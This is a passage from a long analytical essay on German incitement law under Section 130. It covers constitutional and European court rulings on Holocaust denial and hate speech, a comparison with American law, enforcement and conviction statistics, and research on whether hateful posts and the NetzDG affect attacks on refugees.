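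The lawyer had asked why the law protected victims of Nazism and not those of Communism. The answer rests on the claim that Germany's past makes the two cases different, which is a lot to derive from history. Parliament could have avoided the problem with a neutral law against glorifying any regime of mass murder. Paragraph 5 comes fairly close to that because it names no regime, so it probably does not need the exception.

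For everyday cases, the more important part of the decision concerns public peace. The judges held that the state may not suppress an opinion because it is worthless, has dangerous implications or upsets people. They specifically rejected preventing a "poisoning of the intellectual atmosphere" as a reason to interfere. This created a difficulty for paragraph 3, because the parliamentary materials of 1994 had given almost exactly that as its purpose.

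The state may act to protect peacefulness when a statement marks the step towards aggression or law-breaking, for example by calling for action, stirring up emotions so that listeners lose their inhibitions, or intimidating others. The judges said the state needs less justification when the danger is more concrete and direct.

They also worried that "public peace" is too vague to define a crime by itself. They read it mostly as a way to filter out unusual cases. Once a prosecutor has proved that someone publicly glorified Nazi tyranny, a court can normally presume that the public peace was disturbed. The presumption can fail if the remark was incidental, if nobody could take it seriously, or if it was made in a small closed meeting and had no wider effect.

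### Denial and trivialisation in 2018

On 22 June 2018 three judges of the court applied these principles to paragraph 3 in two cases and reached opposite results. In both cases they extended the Wunsiedel exception to that paragraph.

In *1 BvR 673/18* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court let stand a two-year prison sentence for an 89-year-old woman, whom DW's *'Nazi Grandma' loses appeal in top German court* (2018) identified as Ursula Haverbeck. She had written articles claiming that Auschwitz served only to keep prisoners fit for work in the arms industry. These were mostly false statements of fact, which the 1994 ruling had already excluded from constitutional protection.

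The judges also had to explain why Holocaust denial endangers public peace. They argued that, given German history, an audience can only understand it as playing down the crimes, which leads to approving of them. They added that denial can also turn sympathetic listeners against the people accused of inventing the story, and that agitators have used it as a code for hostility towards the groups the Nazis persecuted. Haverbeck's articles fitted this description, as she demanded that the Central Council of Jews correct the record and warned of "the doom of the Jewry" if it did not.

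In *1 BvR 2083/15* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a man's conviction for trivialising Nazi crimes. He had published a recording in which another person attacked an exhibition about the German army under Nazism, accusing the organisers of falsifying material, the Allies of lying propaganda and Holocaust survivors of profiting from lectures. A regional court in Paderborn had fined him 3,000 euros. The constitutional judges did not object to holding him responsible for someone else's words.

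The constitutional judges held that trivialisation does not by itself indicate a danger to peace, so the trial court has to establish that danger separately. The Paderborn court had pointed to damaged public trust in legal certainty and an intolerable degree of contempt, but the judges considered this to be merely repeating the "poisoning" argument. They also held that a far-right readership did not prove a danger.

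The line between the two cases is rather thin. The judges considered denial dangerous because people understand it as trivialisation, yet they would not presume that trivialisation is dangerous. The Paderborn court had found that the recording insinuated that the murders had not happened on the scale that historians accept, which is close to denial. The presumption rests on a view of German history, not on research into how audiences react. Still, the distinction gives trial courts a rule they can apply, and it requires more proof when the statement is less extreme. Convictions for trivialisation remain possible. The Federal Court of Justice upheld one over a Facebook picture from the pandemic of a concentration camp gate with the caption "Vaccination brings freedom".

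Johannes Masing, one of the three judges, argued in a speech, *Wie wir Hass bekämpfen, ohne die Freiheit des Wortes zu verlieren* (Masing, 2026), that peacefulness should guide the interpretation of hate speech offences in general. He conceded that the line is hard to find in a polarised society, where people more readily experience opposing views as intimidation and those views more quickly turn into real intimidation. He also criticised newer rulings on party bans and party funding, in which the court examines whether a party's programme is compatible with the core of the constitution and no longer looks mainly for an aggressive stance. That approach is hard to reconcile with the principle in Wunsiedel that the state may not act against ideas as such.

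### Ruling out lawful meanings

Paragraph 2 has no public peace clause, so a defendant charged under it depends more heavily on the protection provided by the rules for interpreting statements. Courts must ask what a statement means to an unprejudiced and sensible audience, given its wording and context. If it is ambiguous, they may not convict on the punishable meaning until they have excluded the lawful ones with sound reasons. They can convict for a hidden message only if the audience could not avoid inferring it, and they must name the circumstances that show this.

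The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *1 BvR 369/04* (2010) shows how much difference the rule can make. In June 2002 three members of a far-right association in Augsburg put up large posters announcing a campaign for the "repatriation of foreigners", with the slogan "For a German Augsburg worth living in". A local court fined each of them 70 daily rates under paragraph 2. The regional court agreed. It reasoned that the posters implied a city with foreigners in it was not worth living in, and therefore denied foreigners the right to live in the community as equals and attacked their human dignity. It said no other interpretation was possible.

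The constitutional judges found that the posters could also mean that repatriation was one contribution to a broader programme for a better city. That reading presented foreigners as a problem, but not necessarily as contemptible. The text did not say how many foreigners should leave, or whether the association wanted to use incentives or force. The judges agreed that the posters were hostile to foreigners, but the criminal code does not punish such hostility in itself. The regional court could have relied on circumstances outside the text, but it had not named any. The judges sent the case back to Augsburg.

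The regional court's shortcut mattered because human dignity overrides free speech in German law. Judges normally weigh the speaker's freedom against the interest that the speech harms. If they find an attack on human dignity, they skip this weighing, so they must justify that finding with particular care. Trial courts already apply this caution to the slogan "foreigners out", treating it as an attack on dignity only if further circumstances support that reading.

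Lower courts still make such mistakes. In *Verurteilung wegen Volksverhetzungen* (2025), the BayObLG, Bavaria's highest criminal court, objected that trial judges in Nuremberg had picked out individual passages without reading them in the context of the whole text. It also held that a target is not clear enough if the description could fit several quite different groups, and it sent the case back for a new trial.

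Skilled agitators can exploit the rule by writing so that a harmless reading is always available. But it should not protect every coded statement, because a court only has to give sound reasons for rejecting the harmless readings, and it can use the history of a phrase as evidence. The prosecutors who dropped the case about "poisoning wells" because the post did not mention Jews were therefore more cautious than the constitution requires.

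### The European Court of Human Rights

Someone who loses in the Constitutional Court can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which examines whether the conviction was necessary in a democratic society. The Strasbourg court has generally accepted German convictions for Holocaust denial. Pastörs v. Germany (2019) concerned an NPD politician who had spoken in a state parliament of the "so-called Holocaust" and of "Auschwitz projections". German courts had convicted him of defamation and of violating the memory of the dead, not of incitement under Section 130. The Strasbourg court unanimously rejected his free speech complaint as manifestly ill-founded because he had deliberately stated untruths to defame Jews.

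The Strasbourg judges also rejected a complaint by Richard Williamson, a bishop who had denied the Holocaust on Swedish television. According to BayRVR's *Complaint about conviction by German courts for denying the Holocaust* (2019), he argued that he had never intended the statement to be broadcast in Germany and had tried to prevent this. The judges considered only whether the German courts had assessed the facts acceptably.

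Perinçek v. Switzerland (2015) had the opposite outcome. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland, and a Swiss court convicted him of racial discrimination. By ten votes to seven, the Grand Chamber found a violation of his freedom of expression. The majority saw no call for hatred or violence in his statements and no particular tension in Switzerland that made a conviction necessary. It treated Holocaust denial differently, regarding it as a form of antisemitism that is especially dangerous in countries with a Nazi past. Paragraph 5 of Section 130 is easier to defend under this ruling than a plain ban on denial would be, because it requires the statement to be capable of inciting hatred or violence.

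### The American test

The United States Supreme Court set a much higher threshold in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had told a filmed rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government continued to suppress white people. The court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or law-breaking only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A separate rule covers threats against particular people.

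American law also has a rule similar to the general-laws requirement. In R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that singled out certain kinds of hateful expression. The Court has made no exception for Nazi propaganda. *Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law (Part II)* notes that American law on personal honour mostly addresses defamation and does not cover other violations of honour that German law recognises.

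The legal scholar Hong (2025) points out, however, that both systems prohibit the state from banning beliefs as such. In Germany, even racist or antisemitic attitudes are not criminal until they threaten a legal interest. The two systems differ in how early the state may step in.

Suppose a speaker tells 200 supporters at a public rally that the Syrians in their town are vermin and that decent people will one day have to drive them out with clubs. The audience applauds and goes home.

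A German court would first consider whether the speaker might have been calling for stricter deportation policy. The words "vermin" and "clubs" make that hard to believe, but the judges would have to explain why. They would then probably find a call for violence and an attack on human dignity. The public setting would support a finding that the speech could lower inhibitions and intimidate Syrians in the town. The judges could convict the speaker under paragraph 1 although nobody acted on his words.

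An American court would have to acquit him under Brandenburg, because "one day" is not imminent and nothing suggests that the audience was about to attack anyone. Both countries could punish him if he stood outside a Syrian family's house with an armed crowd and urged it to go in immediately. Neither could normally punish him if he only demanded that all Syrians return to Syria. The two countries disagree about speech that may prepare people for violence without triggering it, and the German test does not require proof that violence was likely to follow.

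### Can the Wunsiedel exception travel?

Other countries could adopt the narrow idea of public peace without sharing Germany's history. A law against calling for violence or intimidating people because of their group can be neutral between political views, so it needs no special exception. Almost any legal system could also adopt the rule that courts must rule out plausible lawful meanings of a statement before convicting the speaker. The argument that free speech does not protect proven falsehoods is also general, but it would have little success in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in United States v. Alvarez (2012) that lies do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false.

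The permission to single out the Nazi regime and the presumption that denying its crimes endangers peace both depend on German history. A country that founded its constitutional order in response to its own genocide, most obviously Rwanda, could make a parallel argument. But human rights groups have accused Rwanda's government of using its laws on genocide ideology against critics. A country without such a history would have to show that denial is dangerous in its own circumstances, which Switzerland failed to do in Perinçek.

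Parliament cannot simply extend the Wunsiedel exception, which covers approval of Nazi rule, to other opinions it finds intolerable. The Bundesrat's proposal to punish denial of Israel's right to exist would test this limit. The proposal responds to a current controversy and concerns one particular state, and under Wunsiedel both facts count against treating it as a general law. Its supporters could point to Germany's responsibility for the Holocaust, but a person can reject the state of Israel without approving of Nazi rule.

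## Enforcement from report to conviction

A court can weigh a statement against free speech only after somebody has reported it, the police have found its author, and a prosecutor has decided the case is worth pursuing. Cases drop out at each stage. German statistics show roughly where but not how often, because police, prosecutors and courts count different things.

### From a report to a suspect

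Section 130 does not require a complaint from a victim. Prosecutors must investigate whenever they have concrete grounds to suspect an offence, however they learn of it. They usually learn about online content from others. David Beck, who coordinates hate speech prosecutions in Bavaria from the general prosecutor's office in Munich, said in a March 2024 talk that the authorities do not generally patrol the internet, which should remain free, so they depend on people filing reports (summarised by Seum and Rückert, 2025, in *Erlanger Cybercrime Tag 2024*).

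Someone who sees a public post calling for a mosque to be burned down with the worshippers inside can report it to the police or to a hotline, such as REspect!, which Bavaria supports, or HessenGegenHetze, which the state of Hesse runs. They can also report it to the platform, but the platform may delete it without alerting the authorities. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties and liability of online services, requires platforms to alert the authorities to a suspected crime only if it threatens somebody's life or safety. This post might meet that threshold, but Holocaust denial normally would not.

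A 2021 German law required large platforms to report suspected incitement, along with the user's IP address, to a new office at the Federal Criminal Police (BKA). Google and Meta challenged this duty in court, and in March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne held that it broke EU law. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since largely replaced the German rules. The BKA office, which opened in February 2022, works mainly with reports from hotlines and other authorities. Its staff check whether the content could be criminal, try to identify the author through the platform and the internet provider, and pass the case to the state where the suspect lives.

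Figures from the Hessischer Landtag show how much this filtering removes. Out of 56,000 reports to Hesse's hotline, investigators identified 570 suspects in the state. Hessian police and prosecutors found 270 directly, and the other 300 cases came back to Hesse through the BKA office. That is about one suspect per hundred reports, but it is not a success rate, because the total excludes suspects in other states and people presumably report many posts that are lawful or already reported.

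Beck said that investigators identify the author in many cases, partly by searching for what users have published about themselves elsewhere. In *Lagebild Bayern Hasskriminalität 2025*, Rebstein and Geith report that Bavarian police cleared up 64 per cent of hate crimes in 2025, compared with 49 per cent of all politically motivated crimes. Police count a crime as cleared up when they find a suspect, even if no court convicts anyone. Rebstein and Geith explain the difference partly by the means offenders use, which give investigators more to work with. Posting from an account, for example, leaves more traces than spraying a wall at night.

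Because an account name does not prove who typed a post, investigators can ask a judge for a warrant to search the suspect's home and seize phones and computers. Beck considers searches an important way to obtain these devices, but stresses that each one must be proportionate. A search is hard to justify over a single post that the suspect made under his real name and admits to, but it may be the only way to get evidence when several people could have used an anonymous account.

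### What prosecutors do with the file

Prosecutors close a case if they conclude that the post is lawful or that they could not prove who wrote it. Several closures in Hoven and Witting's files were based on a misreading of Section 130, so prosecutors should have continued some of the cases they closed.

Prosecutors can also drop a case against someone they believe is guilty, if the guilt is minor and prosecution would not serve the public interest. Sometimes they make this conditional on a payment, often to a charity. A judge has to agree before prosecutors drop a minor case under paragraph 1, because that paragraph carries a raised minimum penalty.

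Juvenile law gives prosecutors more room to drop cases, which matters because many suspects are young. Of the 1,459 hate crime suspects whom Bavarian police recorded in 2025, 284 were between 14 and 23. Ten were under 14, too young to be prosecuted. Beck pointed out that paragraph 2 can apply even to two minors who send each other criminal memes, since each gives the content to a person under 18.

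The Thüringer Landtag's *Antisemitische Überfälle, Leugnung des Holocaust und andere Straftaten* (2024) contains a rare breakdown of outcomes. In the first quarter of 2024, prosecutors in Thuringia closed 21 proceedings over antisemitic offences because they had not found an offender. Proceedings against another 18 people also ended. Prosecutors closed seven of these cases on other grounds, usually a lack of sufficient suspicion. Prosecutors or courts dropped six as minor and four under juvenile law, and a court convicted and fined the remaining person. The numbers are small and cover every kind of antisemitic offence, not just incitement, but more than half of the closures were for lack of a known offender.

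When the evidence is strong and the facts are simple, prosecutors often apply for a penal order. A judge can use it to impose a fine or, if the accused has a defence lawyer, a suspended prison term of up to one year. The accused then has two weeks to object and get a trial. A suspect embarrassed by an old post may well prefer to pay, so some arguable cases probably never get a full hearing on what the statement meant.

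In German courts generally, more than four in five adults convicted of a crime receive a fine. Incitement cases probably follow the same pattern, although the minimum in paragraph 1 pushes the amount up. A fine for a first conviction appears on the certificate of conduct that employers ask for only if it exceeds that minimum of 90 daily rates. Judges can suspend prison terms of up to two years if they expect the offender not to reoffend. That is hard to expect of someone like Ursula Haverbeck, who kept repeating the same denial after earlier convictions.

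### The national police figures

German police recorded 7,673 cases of incitement under Section 130 in 2025, according to *Bundesweite Fallzahlen 2025 Politisch motivierte Kriminalität*, the national factsheet on politically motivated crime. That was 16 per cent fewer than the 9,122 recorded in 2024. The justice ministry cited a sharp rise in such cases when it proposed a higher maximum penalty in December 2025.

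Incitement made up about 9 per cent of the 85,837 politically motivated offences in 2025. Propaganda offences, including the use of banned symbols, were four times as common. Police attributed 5,547 of the incitement cases to the far right, 889 to foreign ideologies, 164 to religious ideologies and 82 to the left. They could not place the remaining 991 in any of these categories.

The fall does not show that people posted less hatred, because they may have become less willing to report it. Beck gave a similar warning about rising figures, which may only reflect a greater willingness to report. He did see a considerable increase in criminal antisemitic content online after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which would have raised the 2024 count.

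The figures for 2026 are not yet usable, because the states were preparing for a new reporting system and held back many cases until June. By 30 April they had reported 409 far-right incitement cases for the first quarter, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Politisch motivierte Kriminalität-rechts im ersten Quartal 2026* (2026). At the pace of 2025 there would have been nearly 1,400. The table lists no cases for Saxony, which is not a credible count.

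### Why the statistics do not fit together

Dividing convictions by police cases does not give a true conviction rate, mainly because the two figures measure different things.

The police figures above come from a special reporting system for politically motivated crime. Officers enter a case at the start of the investigation, usually before a prosecutor has looked at it. If the prosecutor later decides that the post was only an insult, or no offence, the state police are supposed to correct the entry. The system counts events. A riot with several suspects is one case, however many complaints and investigations follow, and police assign it to the year in which it happened, according to *Politisch motivierte Kriminalität in Berlin 2024*. According to Landtag NRW, police also enter Section 130 offences for which they have found no political motive, because the guidelines treat incitement as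 an offence against the security of the state.

By contrast, police enter a case in the general crime statistics only when they have finished with it and hand it to the prosecutors, according to *Polizeiliche Kriminalstatistik Deutschland 2024*. They also leave out offences against state security. An incitement case from November could therefore appear in the political figures for one year and, if it belongs in the general statistics at all, in those for the next. Adding the two totals would count some cases twice and miss others.

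Court statistics count people, and only those whose case has ended in a final decision. Hessisches Statistisches Landesamt's *Rechtskräftig abgeurteilte und verurteilte Personen in Hessen 2024* (2025) is typical. It includes penal orders but omits people whose cases prosecutors dropped. If a court convicts someone of several offences together, statisticians record the person only under the most serious one, so someone convicted of both incitement and assault may be counted only under assault. A man who wrote thirty posts may account for thirty police cases but only one convicted person. Convicted people can also outnumber police cases, as when five people share responsibility for one leaflet.

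Court statistics also provide little information about motive. According to Senat Bremen's *Hasskriminalität und rechte Gewalt* (2026), the judiciary has recorded far-right offences separately since 1992 and hate crime only since 2019. The hate crime series was meant to close the gap between police and court figures, but as of September 2025 the Federal Office of Justice had published no figures for years after 2020. In *Ihre Schriftliche Frage Nr. 9/262*, a letter from the justice ministry to a member of parliament, Kramme (2025) attributed the delay mainly to poor data that officials can correct only case by case with the states. Kramme also wrote that these statistics carry great political weight. A five-year gap seems at odds with that importance, particularly while parliament is discussing heavier penalties.

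### Bavaria and Rhineland-Palatinate

The state figures are more detailed. Rebstein and Geith, who work for the Bavarian state police, have published a five-year series. Every prosecution office in Bavaria has a hate speech specialist, and Beck's team in Munich coordinates them and handles prominent cases itself.

| Year | Section 130 cases | All hate crimes | Hate crimes committed online | Share of all hate crimes cleared up |
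| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 691 | 1,225 | 409 | 58% |
| 2022 | 522 | 1,186 | 330 | 64% |
| 2023 | 827 | 1,867 | 693 | 68% |
| 2024 | 849 | 2,021 | 695 | 65% |
| 2025 | 760 | 2,084 | 760 | 64% |

The table includes only cases that the police classed as hate crime. The number 760 appears twice for 2025 by coincidence. Incitement fell from more than half of all hate crimes in 2021 to just over a third in 2025. Part of the reason may be the offence of hateful insult in Section 192a, which was new at the time. Bavarian police recorded three such cases in 2021 and 90 in 2025, and they might previously have recorded some of those messages as incitement.

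Beck's figures from the prosecutors' side are much higher than the police count. He put online hate proceedings in Bavaria at between 2,000 and 2,500 for 2021 and 2022 and at just over 3,000 for 2023. The police counted 693 online hate crimes in 2023, less than a quarter of that. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Prosecutors can open several proceedings over what the police treat as one event, and they assign each one to the year they open it. They may also define online hate more broadly, to include abuse of politicians, whereas the police look for prejudice against a group.

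According to Beck, prosecutors discontinued a third of the proceedings. He added that they record the figures by calendar year and that some cases take much longer than others, so the figure does not follow one set of cases from start to finish. The other two thirds include open cases and acquittals as well as convictions. Multiplying the discontinued share by the police clear-up rate would be invalid, because some of the discontinued cases are presumably those in which the police had found no suspect.

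In Rhineland-Palatinate, police recorded 1,444 far-right offences in 2025, of which 252 were incitement, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Politisch motivierte Kriminalität* (2026). About half of the incitement offences (124) took place online, compared with less than a quarter of far-right offences overall. The rest happened offline, in places like streets, trains and pubs, so much of the work under Section 130 still does not involve online platforms. Police classed 237 of the 252 as hate crime, which suggests the Bavarian table misses few incitement cases.

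### Austria

Austria is a useful comparison because it publishes figures from its prosecutors and courts together. A table published by Österreichisches Parlament (2026) lists 942 new cases in 2025 under Section 283 of the Austrian criminal code, the country's incitement offence. An earlier table from Österreichisches Parlament lists 724 for 2024.

The justice ministry's answer also includes a table of convictions, which lists 47 under Section 283 (Österreichisches Parlament, 2026). Neither the table nor the question it answers gives a year, but the justice minister's covering letter shows that the inquiry concerned 2025 (Sporrer, 2026, *rechtsextreme, rassistische und antisemitische Straftaten im Jahr 2025*). Sporrer explained in a later answer that the ministry dates new cases by when they arrive and outcomes by when they are decided (Sporrer, 2026, *Zahlen zu Verurteilungen und Diversionen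 im Bereich rechtsextremer Straftaten*). The 47 are therefore almost certainly convictions from 2025, but many of the cases will have begun in 2024 or earlier. The ministry's system cannot separate final judgments from others, so some of the convictions may still be overturned on appeal.

The 47 convictions equal 5 per cent of that year's 942 cases and 6.5 per cent of the previous year's 724. Neither figure is a true conviction rate, but both suggest that few cases end in conviction. The main reason may be the same as in Thuringia, that investigators lack names for many suspects. Austrian prosecutors investigated 1,427 people under Section 283 in 2025, and the Austrian parliament lists the sex of 372 of them as "U". This probably stands for *unbekannt* (unknown), which would mean that investigators had no name for about a quarter of the suspects.

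Austria's figures under Section 283 are not fully comparable with Germany's because Austria prosecutes Holocaust denial under a separate 1947 law that bans Nazi activity. There were another 218 new denial cases and 14 convictions under that law in 2025, but including them hardly changes the ratio. The same law also covers much of the Nazi propaganda that Germany divides between Sections 130 and 86a. It led to 190 convictions in all, far more than Section 283 did.

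### How many cases can prosecutors handle?

No German authority publishes a figure for how many online hate cases prosecutors can handle, so any estimate has to start from past caseloads. Bavarian prosecutors took on just over 3,000 online hate proceedings in 2023, and the state has a little under a sixth of Germany's population. If every other state handled as many per resident, the national total would be about 19,000 a year.

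These include insults, threats and banned symbols. In Bavaria, incitement accounted for 44 per cent of the hate crimes that police recorded in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2025. Applying those shares to 19,000 gives between 7,000 and 8,400 incitement proceedings. The national police counts of 7,673 and 9,122 are similar, although they also include offline cases. The present system can probably handle 7,000 to 9,000 Section 130 cases a year.

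"Deal with" here means that someone opens a file and eventually makes a decision, often to close it. The estimate assumes that the other states have specialists like Bavaria's and that incitement makes up the same share of prosecutors' cases as of police cases. Both assumptions are doubtful. According to Senat von Berlin's *Verbrechen im Internet* (2025), Berlin's central office for hate crime has no posts of its own and consists of three departments that also have other duties. Scaling up by population is also crude. Applied to Bavaria's 760 police cases from 2025, it gives about 4,800 for the whole country, well below the actual number.

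The estimate also describes past workload, not a fixed limit. Bavaria's caseload grew by between a fifth and a half within about a year, and Beck did not describe a collapse. If each proceeding took five hours of a prosecutor's time, a figure chosen only for illustration, 19,000 proceedings would occupy about 60 of Germany's more than 6,000 prosecutors full time. Ten times as many proceedings would occupy about 600, roughly a tenth of the profession, not counting the police officers who trace accounts and examine seized phones or the judges who sign warrants and hear objections. Such an increase is conceivable if software writes the posts, but prosecutors could handle it only by dropping far more cases or giving up other work.

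## What the offence achieves and what it costs

Supporters of Section 130 usually justify it in two ways. One is that hateful speech leads to violence, so punishing it early protects people from attack. The other is that people should be able to live in a country without strangers publicly declaring that their group does not belong there, even if no one ever attacks them. Different evidence is relevant to each. A fall in attacks would not show that anyone felt more at home, and the second justification would still hold if research found that posts never cause violence.

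### Equal standing and its critics

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, gave the second justification its best-known form in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). People who go to work or take their children to school normally rely, without thinking, on others treating them as members of society in good standing. Waldron calls this assurance and regards it as a public good, like clean air. A poster that describes a family's religious group as vermin damages that assurance and also shows other people who hate the group that they are not alone. Waldron distinguishes this harm from being offended. In his view, the law should not protect Muslims from ridicule of their beliefs, but it may protect them from the claim that Muslims are unfit to live among other people. He worries most about words that stay visible, such as those on posters and websites, and less about an insult shouted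 in the street.

The German idea of an attack on human dignity is close to this. The argument's weakness is that assurance is hard to measure. A ban may also hide hatred without reducing it, and some people would rather know which of their neighbours despise them.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected to hate speech laws on grounds of democratic legitimacy in his foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009). His objection does not depend on hateful speech being harmless. Suppose a landlord wants to refuse Turkish tenants, but the law forbids it. On Dworkin's view, the majority may fairly force him to obey only if he had a chance to influence the decision by saying what he thinks, however hateful. If the state silences him first, it loses part of its right to enforce the law against him.

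Waldron replied that legitimacy comes in degrees. The landlord can still vote, found a party and argue for repeal in language that does not degrade anyone, and few people think Britain's discrimination laws lost their authority when Britain banned stirring up racial hatred. This answer works well where the law still lets people express the underlying political position, as when German courts protect demands for "repatriation". It works less well for paragraphs 3 and 4. Someone who approves of Nazi rule cannot express that opinion in public even in milder language, because parliament has banned the opinion itself. Dworkin wanted European countries to repeal their bans on Holocaust denial.

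In a survey by researchers at the University of Mannheim, two thirds of German respondents favoured far-reaching sanctions for extreme hate speech, and more than 95 per cent wanted platforms to restrict it. This popular support does not settle the dispute, because Dworkin was concerned about the people who are outvoted.

Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes a more practical case in *HATE* (2018). She argues that such laws are bound to be vague, so officials will apply them according to their own prejudices, often against the minorities the laws were supposed to protect. The German figures do not fit this very well, since police attribute more than 70 per cent of incitement cases to the far right. Still, her worry about discretion has some support among German criminal lawyers. About 40 professors discussed speech offences in Munich in October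 2024, and most of the lectures appear in *Strafrecht und Meinungsfreiheit* (2025), a special issue of the criminal policy journal KriPoZ. The participants argued over whether the slogan "From the river to the sea" attacks the physical existence of Jews in the region or only the present political situation, and they considered it unavoidable that political views influence how lawyers apply Section 130.

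Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer who directs a free speech institute, and his colleague Natalie Alkiviadou think people should answer online hatred only with counterspeech, meaning replies to it. According to an article by von Wyl, they point out that YouTube's automated moderation deleted thousands of videos in which Syrian opposition members had documented the civil war. They also warn that if a European rule banned online everything that is illegal offline, it would extend Hungary's anti-LGBT law to the internet.

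Counterspeech has some experimental support. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) had accounts reply to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy led users to delete somewhat more of their old messages and post slightly fewer new ones over the next four weeks. Jokes and warnings about social consequences had no consistent effect. The effects of empathy were small, so the experiment supports trying counterspeech but hardly shows that it can replace the law.

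### Do hateful posts lead to attacks?

The best-known German evidence on violence is *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, by the economists Müller and Schwarz (2019). They collected data on 3,335 incidents, from graffiti to arson, directed at refugees between January 2015 and February 2017, and assigned them to 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two thirds of the incidents involved damage to refugee housing.

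*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller, 2022) measures online sentiment by counting weekly posts about refugees on the AfD's Facebook page and the page's active users in each municipality. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places with many active users. Each additional standard deviation of active users was associated with a 10 per cent higher probability of an incident in a given week. A standard deviation is roughly the difference between a town with three active users per 10,000 residents, which was average, and one with six.

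Such towns may simply contain more people hostile to refugees, who both use the page and commit the attacks. To test this explanation, Müller and Schwarz looked at Facebook and local internet outages, which presumably had nothing to do with anyone's attitudes. During these outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. It was also weaker when other news, such as the Brexit vote or the European football championship, drew attention away from refugees. As a further check, they replaced AfD users with fans of Nutella's Facebook page, whose popularity has little to do with politics, and again found more attacks in places with many Nutella fans when refugees were a prominent topic on the AfD page.

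This design is clever, but the outages provide limited evidence. Facebook had major outages in about nine of the 111 weeks. The summary statistics imply only around 300 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. At the sample's average rate, about two attacks would have occurred across all of them. Larger towns may have had more attacks, but the internet result still depends on very few events. The 2019 draft states that outages "fully undo" the correlation, but the abstract of the published version, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), no longer includes that phrase.

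The two economists think social media spreads and strengthens hostility that has other causes, and may push some people who are already close to violence into acting. This reading of their results is plausible and supports the general idea behind the prevention argument. But they counted posts about refugees on a party's page, most of which were probably legal. If a large volume of lawful hostility contributes to attacks, prosecuting the few posts that meet the definition of incitement might not prevent many of them.

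### The Network Enforcement Act

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to get hateful posts off the internet without waiting for prosecutors. Social media companies with more than two million users in Germany had to provide a way to report posts that broke certain provisions of the criminal code, including Section 130, and remove obviously unlawful ones within 24 hours of a report. From January 2018, companies faced fines of up to 50 million euros for what Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* describes as systemic failure to delete, so a single missed post was not enough. HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024) explains that the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online platforms since 17 February 2024, replaces the German law.

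Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee. They used Google software to score each tweet's "toxicity", roughly the share of readers who would find it rude or disrespectful, and compared users whose earlier tweets had been especially toxic with everyone else. After the law passed, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19 per cent of the previous average. In a separate comparison, the fall for AfD followers was about 5 per cent.

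In the economists' example, the 19 per cent is about the difference between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany", which scores 0.92, and "these refugees should get out of Germany", which scores 0.84. A prosecutor might well investigate the first sentence, while the second is normally lawful. The software gives them similar scores, so the study measures how harsh tweets were and cannot show how many were criminal.

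The economists then examined 10,080 incidents against refugees between 2016 and 2019. Municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD Facebook followers per head had 1 per cent fewer incidents after the law than they would otherwise have had. The economists also combined data from 21 countries to estimate how many violent hate crimes Germany would have had without the law. The actual number was about 250 a year lower. The two results are hard to compare because the first concerns only differences between German towns, while the second covers hate crime against all groups. The second also depends heavily on how well other countries' hate crime records can stand in for Germany's.

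The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder for attackers to find each other and organise. The economists also used a large household survey that had asked the same people about refugees in 2016 and 2018. Social media users had not become friendlier towards refugees than non-users, so if the law prevented attacks, it apparently did so without changing attitudes.

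Removal also has drawbacks that these figures do not measure. In their 2022 version, Schwarz and colleagues cautioned against taking the results as blanket support for moderation, because they had not measured the effect on legitimate debate. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz later examined five million American political tweets in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* and found that deleting the toxic ones significantly changed the content of the remaining discussion. Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that language models could soften hateful posts instead. That might distort a debate less than deletion, but it would attribute to people words they had not written.

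Platforms may remove too much legal content and too little illegal content. Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France and Sweden* describes a study in which most of the deleted comments had been legal. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had deleted them, so the finding does not prove that fear of fines caused the deletions. HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported that platforms had removed only about half of the illegal content it flagged under the newer EU rules, even though it appealed after every refusal.

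### What this says about punishment

Section 130, under which people can be fined or imprisoned for what they post, applied both before and after the NetzDG made companies liable to fines, so comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of Section 130. Jiménez Durán and colleagues accept that some users may have moderated their language because they feared prosecution, though they describe actual legal cases as extremely rare. They also had access only to surviving tweets, so they could not distinguish posts that Twitter deleted from posts that nobody wrote.

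The evidence supports having a legal standard for removal, but it doesn't strengthen or weaken the case for punishment. Defenders of Section 130 can argue that platforms need a definition of what to remove and that the criminal code supplied one. Müller and Schwarz recommend basing moderation on existing laws to avoid new restrictions on speech. But parliament could define unlawful content without also threatening its author with prison.

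General research on deterrence is not very encouraging either. The American criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. For incitement that likelihood is low, especially when the author is anonymous. A more direct test would compare how incitement changed in areas that appointed specialist prosecutors like Bavaria's with how it changed in areas that did not. That would still be difficult, because specialists also encourage people to report more.

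### Did Weimar try this already?

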